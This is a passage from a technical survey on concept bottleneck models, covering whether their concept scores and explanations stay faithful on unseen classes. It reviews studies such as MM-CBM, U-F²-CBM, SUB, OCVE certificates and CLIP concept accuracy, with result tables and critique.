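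A user study compared explanations from MM-CBM, including its zero-shot version, with those from SpLiCE. Participants saw 100 ImageNet photographs, each with its correct label and the five main concepts from each method, and judged which explanation was better. They found the zero-shot model's concepts more relevant than SpLiCE's in 55.3% of cases and more informative in 56.3%, compared with 64.5% and 66.6% for the model trained on ImageNet's classes. Participants thus only slightly preferred the zero-shot explanations, and seeing the correct label may have led them to favour concepts that fit the label over concepts that fit the picture.

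The two versions also differ in how much of a logit a list of five concepts explains. The trained models use only the five largest contributions to each logit, so the list explains the whole logit. Removing the top three concepts lowered ImageNet accuracy from 81.7% to 12.9%, while removing three random contributing concepts lowered it to 47.8%. The zero-shot model adds up all the positive contributions, so a list of five leaves out the rest.

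### U-F²-CBM, which gets its weights from text alone

EZPC and MM-CBM both depend on CLIP. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) does something similar with ordinary image classifiers. It takes a classifier already trained on ImageNet and adds a small network that maps the classifier's image vectors into the space of a sentence encoder, a model that turns texts into vectors. The network is trained on images without labels to place each image so that its similarities to the 1,000 class names reproduce the classifier's own probabilities.

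After that, nothing further needs training. Let the rows of $C$ be the text vectors of the concepts and those of $U$ the vectors of the class names, and let $f$ be the mapped image vector. The concept scores are $Cf$, the concept weights are $UC^\top$, and the logits are

$$z = (UC^\top)(Cf) = U\,(C^\top C)\,f.$$

This is EZPC's formula with fixed concept vectors in place of the trained matrix. Rotating these vectors would require replacing the phrases, so each vector still matches its name. But the predictions now also depend on the list of concepts. If the list repeats a concept or includes two close synonyms, the classifier counts the same feature twice.

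This formula works well in MM-CBM with untrained concept vectors, although it recognised almost nothing with them in CLIP's space. With 20,000 common English words as concepts, a ResNet-50 reached 73.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the original classifier. The best of the 40 classifiers reached 86.4%, down from 87.5%. Sammani and colleagues don't compare the two cases, but a likely reason is that they train the mapping to put images right next to their class names, which should avoid CLIP's modality gap. The sentence encoder may also spread unrelated words further apart.

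These accuracies exceed those of the CLIP-based concept classifiers in the same comparison, which were trained on labels and reached at most 79.5%. However, all 40 classifiers had already learned ImageNet's classes from labelled images, so "unsupervised" refers only to the steps added afterwards. The test also included only seen classes.

One experiment by Sammani and colleagues comes closer to testing new classes. They had ImageNet classifiers sort 140 photographs under two names that are not ImageNet classes, "waterbird" and "landbird". Five classifiers scored between 52.9% and 54.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Sammani and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the classifiers' reliance on the background, and reducing the scores of all concepts except those about birds did raise accuracy to about 59%. But the mapping was trained to place images relative to only ImageNet's 1,000 class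 names, so the low accuracy may instead mean that it does not carry over to other names.

Weights computed from a class name also depend on which meaning the encoder gives that name. With the list of common words, the top concepts for ImageNet's "drake", a male duck, include "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the sentence encoder associates the name more strongly with the musician than with the bird. For the African grey, a parrot, they include "Ethiopian" and "purple". Sammani and colleagues note that such errors make up only about 0.01% of the total score. But the list has 20,000 words, so an average word contributes 0.005%, and these words ranked high enough to appear in the explanation.

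## Whether concept scores stay correct on unseen classes

EZPC and MM-CBM can give any named class a row of concept weights, but those weights only help if the concept scores they multiply are correct. In the zebra example, CLIP scored "striped" and "hoofed" correctly, and only the weights were missing. On a real unseen class, the scores can be wrong too, and then even perfect weights may give a wrong answer or a false explanation.

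### How a belly detector learns the bird

Suppose we train a detector for "red belly" on photographs of known birds. The usual labels are the same for a whole species, so every photograph of a red-bellied species counts as a positive example, even if a branch hides the belly. Let $a_{kj}$ be 1 if species $k$ has concept $j$ and 0 otherwise. The detector with the lowest expected loss on such labels outputs

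$$\hat p_j(x) = \sum_k p(k \mid x)\, a_{kj},$$

where $p(k \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ shows species $k$. In other words, it can identify the bird and look up the answer.

Computing concept scores from species probabilities works on known species but can fail on unseen ones. If an unseen bird has a red belly but otherwise resembles a known brown-bellied species, the detector might give that known species a probability of 0.8, another species without a red belly 0.1, and a red-bellied species 0.1. The score for "red belly" is then 0.1, even though the belly is visible.

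CLIP learned from captions instead of species labels, so the formula doesn't describe it exactly. CLIP may still learn a similar shortcut, because captions also pair properties with the animals that usually have them.

### Birds with one changed property

In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) separate a property from the species by generating pictures of known birds with one property replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Image generators tend to draw an ordinary blue jay instead, so the researchers generate two pictures from the same random noise, one of a blue jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. Early on, they average the generator's steps wherever the two pictures nearly agree. They gradually loosen this link so that the pictures develop separately, then discard the second one.

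They made 500 pictures for each combination, and a model that answers questions about images selected the 50 to which it gave the highest scores for showing the new property. People then removed unreliable properties and combinations, which left 38,400 pictures covering 768 combinations of 33 species and 32 properties. In a sample covering the 17 properties that the concept bottleneck models also use, people judged 98.9% of the labels correct.

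The concept bottleneck models had trained on real photographs from CUB. The table also includes a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. Figures are in per cent:

| Model | Detects the new property | Still reports the removed one | Accuracy for these properties on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept model, species labels | 40.8 | 48.4 | 95.9 |
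| The same, trained jointly with the classifier | 34.3 | 46.0 | 96.1 |
| Concept model, labels for each photograph | 32.8 | 26.4 | 81.6 |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7 | 12.8 | 77.9 |
| People | 94.0 | 3.2 | 79.4 |

The first two models reported the missing original property more often than the visible new one. For one altered blue jay, the model's concept predictions were exactly those of an ordinary blue jay. Their 96% accuracy on CUB didn't reveal the problem because predictions were scored against species-level labels, which a model can match by recognising the species. Those labels often don't fit the individual photograph. When a property was labelled present for a species, annotators of the individual photograph agreed only 57.5% of the time.

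Bader and colleagues stress that every concept model detected the new property less often than a coin flip would. That comparison is a little harsh, since most birds lack most properties and a sensible detector will report a property as absent more often than present. This tendency was extreme in a model with a separate network for each concept, which reported the new property only 0.39% of the time and never reported the removed one. The concept embedding model did respond to the change, reporting the new property over three times as often as the removed one.

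These are altered pictures of known species. A bird from a new species would differ from the known ones in several ways at once, which could weaken the shortcut or make it harder to detect.

### Certificates for new combinations

If some scores are wrong, a classifier could still decline to answer when its evidence is weak. *What You See Is What You Certify* (Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues, 2026) studies when such a classifier deserves trust. It uses a table that lists which variant of each part a class has. A model reads the variant of each part in an image or reports that the part is not visible. If exactly one class in the table fits all the readings, the model issues a certificate for that class. Otherwise it abstains.

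A certificate carries a limited logical guarantee. For each rival class, count the readings that rule it out, and let $d$ be the smallest of these counts. If the table is correct and includes the true class, a wrong certificate requires at least $d$ misread parts, because every reading that rules out the true class must be wrong. If the model reads $m$ parts with independent errors of probability at most $\varepsilon$, the chance of a wrong certificate with at least $d$ such readings is at most

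$$\binom{m}{d}\,\varepsilon^d.$$

With five parts and an error rate of 1%, that is 5% for $d = 1$ and 0.1% for $d = 2$. But errors are often not independent. A model that recognises a familiar bird and fills in its usual parts can get several parts wrong at once, and its readings will still agree with one another.

Ngo and colleagues designed OCVE to prevent this. It locates each part, crops it, greys out everything around it and passes the crop to a separate small network for that part. The network for wings therefore can't infer what the wing looks like from the beak. The researchers compared OCVE with a joint model that reads all parts from the whole image.

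The main test uses FunnyBirds, a dataset of cartoon birds in which each of 50 classes is a unique combination of five parts. Ten classes were unseen, but all their part variants also occurred in seen classes, so only the combinations were new. Results on birds with all their parts, with all 50 classes as possible answers:

| Model | Accuracy, seen | Accuracy, unseen | Wrong certificates, seen | Wrong certificates, unseen |
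|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 93.3% | 13.3% | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| OCVE | 82.3% | 91.7% | 0.16% | 0.39% |

The joint model identified at least 97% of the visible parts correctly on seen classes, but only 24% of the tails on unseen classes. After Ngo and colleagues retrained it, 99.8% of its wrong certificates for unseen birds were for a seen class. One unseen bird differed from a seen one only in its wing. The joint model predicted the wing that had appeared with the bird's beak in training, and certified the bird as the seen class.

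Part of OCVE's advantage came from its labels, because it learned only from visible parts. When the joint model was given the same labels and part finder, its error rate over all unseen-class images, including birds with missing parts, fell from 93% to 60%. Separate networks for each part, each given the full image, had an error rate of 5.6%, compared with 0.5% for OCVE. The cutouts didn't have to be tight, since crops three times the size of the part, which usually included other parts, still gave an error rate of about 1%. It remains unclear why training on the full image does so much more harm than training on these larger crops.

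OCVE's certificates were much less reliable on real photographs than on FunnyBirds. For unseen traffic signs, OCVE lowered the share of wrong certificates from 99.8% to 67%. All 29 certificates with $d = 2$ for these signs were wrong, while none of the 1,195 FunnyBirds certificates with $d$ of at least 2 were. In 16 of the 29, the same network had misread both the symbol and the text.

CUB's properties don't fit neatly into a table, so Ngo and colleagues instead certified a species if the answer stayed the same after they removed any one body region. With only the 50 unseen species as possible answers, 17.7% of the certificates from separate regions were wrong, compared with 34.3% for a joint model. With all 200 species as possible answers and no correction for bias towards seen species, 74% of the certificates for unseen birds were wrong.

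The table of classes also has to be correct. Replacing 5% of FunnyBirds' entries with wrong variants raised OCVE's error rate from 0.5% to 4.4%, and replacing 10% raised it to 11.2%. A language model that lists a yellow bill for the black-footed albatross would introduce this kind of error.

### CLIP's scores against human labels

Ngo and colleagues didn't test concept scores taken directly from a vision-language model, which most of the methods in the preceding sections use. An early measurement of these comes from Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*. They compared CLIP's scores with human labels on three datasets, then trained an additional layer on a few labelled images per class. Accuracies in per cent:

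| Dataset | Class accuracy with CLIP's scores | Concept accuracy, CLIP | Concept accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (312 concepts) | 75.84 | 24.43 | 63.53 |
| Animals with Attributes 2 (85 concepts) | 90.14 | 49.02 | 81.13 |
| RIVAL (18 concepts) | 95.63 | 58.85 | 77.48 |

The 24.43% presumably measures matches among the concepts that are present. It can't be the share of correct yes-or-no answers over all 312 concepts, because most are absent from any one bird and answering "no" every time would score higher. CLIP tended to assign a bird's main colour to its whole body. For one bird with a yellow body, the four highest-scoring concepts were a yellow throat, upper tail, bill and under tail.

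The training needed labels for eight images per class on RIVAL (0.1% of the available labels), ten on the animal dataset (1.4%) and nine on CUB (30%). All the classes were seen. One part of the training pushes the scores of images from the same class together and those of different classes apart. This may not help on unseen classes, because it also rewards a layer for recognising the class and repeating its usual concepts.

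In 2025, Bader and colleagues tested six vision-language models on their altered bird pictures. For each picture, the model chose among the options for one feature, such as the possible crown colours, or "none". CLIP's large version picked the new property in 45.5% of pictures, SigLIP in 45.7%, the newer SigLIP 2 in 40.0%, and EVA-CLIP, the best of the six, in 46.8%. Random guessing would have scored 9.3%, and people scored 92.4%. The models therefore detect many of the changes, but they chose the bird's original property in 18% to 27% of pictures, two to three times as often as chance.

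Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked GPT-4o whether the highest-scoring concepts fit each image. On CUB, GPT-4o judged that 36.1% of CLIP's concepts fit, compared with 58.8% of LaBo's and 72.5% of those from the paper's own model, CoAt-CBM. CoAt-CBM learns a separate image vector for each concept, and its training includes a loss that raises the scores of the concepts listed for the correct class above all others.

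Removing that loss barely affected classification but ruined the concepts:

| CoAt-CBM | CIFAR-10, class accuracy | CIFAR-10, fitting concepts | CUB, class accuracy | CUB, fitting concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the loss | 98.51% | 89.64% | 89.13% | 72.49% |
| Without it | 98.43% | 9.88% | 88.47% | 37.61% |

A classifier can therefore get over 98% of images right while nine in ten of its top concepts don't fit the image. The loss restores the concepts, but it allows the same shortcut because it uses the same concept list for every image of a class. Zhong and colleagues tested only seen classes. GPT-4o's judgements may also differ from people's.

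### Concepts missing from the image-text pairs

A vision-language model might also lack any link between a word and the appearance of what it names. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this situation in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*. They used image-text pairs to connect an image network trained only to classify ImageNet with a language model trained only on text. From the pairs, they removed a few concepts that both models had already learned, including zebras, bananas and pizzas. They filtered out any pair whose caption contained the concept's name or whose image CLIP scored as similar to it.

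They then tested whether the combined model could name the missing concepts in about 100 photographs of each:

| Model | Concepts removed from the pairs | Full set of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Matching images with texts, 210 million parameters | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Writing captions, 210 million parameters | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 21.5% | 87.3% |

The language part of the trained LLaVA model could still answer questions about the missing concepts. But when the full model was shown a zebra, it described "a black and white striped giraffe". It described the stripes correctly but couldn't connect the animal with its name. More complex connections between the two parts of the small captioning model raised accuracy only from 1.2% to 2.2%.

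Gideoni and colleagues explain the failure mathematically. A linear map can turn every concept's image vector into its text vector only if each linear relation among the image vectors also holds among the text vectors. For example, if "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" in the image vectors, it must also do so in the text vectors. They tested word analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". Every text model had the right answer among its ten nearest concepts more than 75% of the time, while every vision model did so less than 45% of the time. This result also weakens the argument for CAST, which assumes that concepts combine in the same way in both spaces.

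They conclude that larger models won't solve the problem on their own. The experiment only partly supports this, because the largest model did much better than the small ones, though some of that improvement may be due to leakage. They once overlooked about 20 pairs with the spelling "tooth brush", which was enough for the large model to detect toothbrushes much more often. A stricter image filter also roughly halved the large model's accuracy on the missing concepts.

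All the removed concepts were common objects, and CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs surely include zebras. The result matters more for details that captions rarely mention, such as the colour of a bird's under tail. Recognising an unseen species may depend on such a detail, and the detail's name and a good image encoder wouldn't be enough to score it.

A model may also have seen both parts of a combination in training, but never together. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on photographs of all classes and tested them on sketches of some. Models also trained on paintings and other styles, but no sketches, reached 30.1% accuracy. Adding sketches of other classes lowered this slightly, to 28.1%, perhaps because the models learned to assign every sketch to one of those classes. When the added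 sketches showed only things that weren't possible answers in the test, accuracy rose to 36.9%. Models trained on sketches of the test classes reached 44.3%. CLIP can therefore handle new combinations to some extent, but the other images in its training data can raise or lower its accuracy on them.

### Evidence that CLIP does hold visual concepts

The poor scores on CUB may partly reflect the wording of the concepts. Zang and colleagues point out that bird experts wrote phrases such as "crested head pattern", which are unlike the captions CLIP was trained on. They looked for concepts that CLIP can recognise instead of starting from a fixed list. They took objects from three million captioned images, used a language model to generate properties for them, and preferred properties that CLIP scored highly on the images where the language model predicted them.

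People then judged the concepts that counted most towards correct classifications of CUB's birds. They found that 67.3% of these described the image, compared with 24.2% for concepts that a language model had proposed without this selection. The selected concepts also covered 71.0% of the important visible properties, compared with 27.0%.

Zang and colleagues also adjusted CLIP's final layers using its own predicted labels and a language model's table of which objects have which properties. After adjustment on ImageNet, the share of concepts that fit bird images rose by 10.3 points and coverage rose by 13.9. With LaBo's concepts, the same procedure lowered these measures by 3.7 and 4.5 points. The concept measures are better evidence of transfer than the classification results, which barely changed.

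The result shows that CLIP has learned usable concepts, but not that its scores are reliable for every unseen class. Raters looked only at correctly classified images, and the weights that determined the top concepts came from training on the birds. The selection also favours concepts that CLIP recognises well and that many objects share, while a new species may need a rarer one. The low accuracies on expert lists are therefore compatible with the higher ones here, because accuracy depends heavily on which concepts are tested.

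### What a faithful explanation requires

If a classifier never trained on zebras, the explanation "this is a zebra because it is striped" is faithful only if the score for "striped" comes from stripes in the photograph, the weight on "striped" reflects that zebras are striped, and the answer depends on both. The answer can be correct even if any of these conditions fails.

Checking whether a concept score is correct on an unseen class requires either images in which the property differs from what is typical of the class, as in SUB, or human labels for photographs of the unseen class. Agreement with class-level labels isn't enough to show that the score is correct, and a high score can also come from leaked information about the class.

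A concept weight is correct only if it matches a description of the class that doesn't come from the classifier, such as the zebra's row in the old table of animal attributes. Correct logits can't replace this check, and neither can a text encoder's associations, such as the link between hammock and sea in EZPC.

Changing the image is a more informative test of whether the decision depends on the evidence than deleting the largest contributions, which can't settle the question, as the rotated kestrel example showed. Ngo and colleagues greyed out a part of an unseen bird so that at least two classes fitted what was still visible. The models should then have abstained, but the joint model still issued a certificate in 60% of cases, and OCVE did in 2.3%. Changing the concepts, as in the random-word experiments, is a complementary test. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* recommends comparing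 relevant and irrelevant concept lists as standard practice.

OCVE comes close to meeting all three conditions on cartoon birds. It identifies each part from its own cutout, a correct table links parts to classes, and the certificate uses nothing else. To do this, it gives up what made CLIP attractive, since it needs training images with marked parts and can identify only variants it has already learned.
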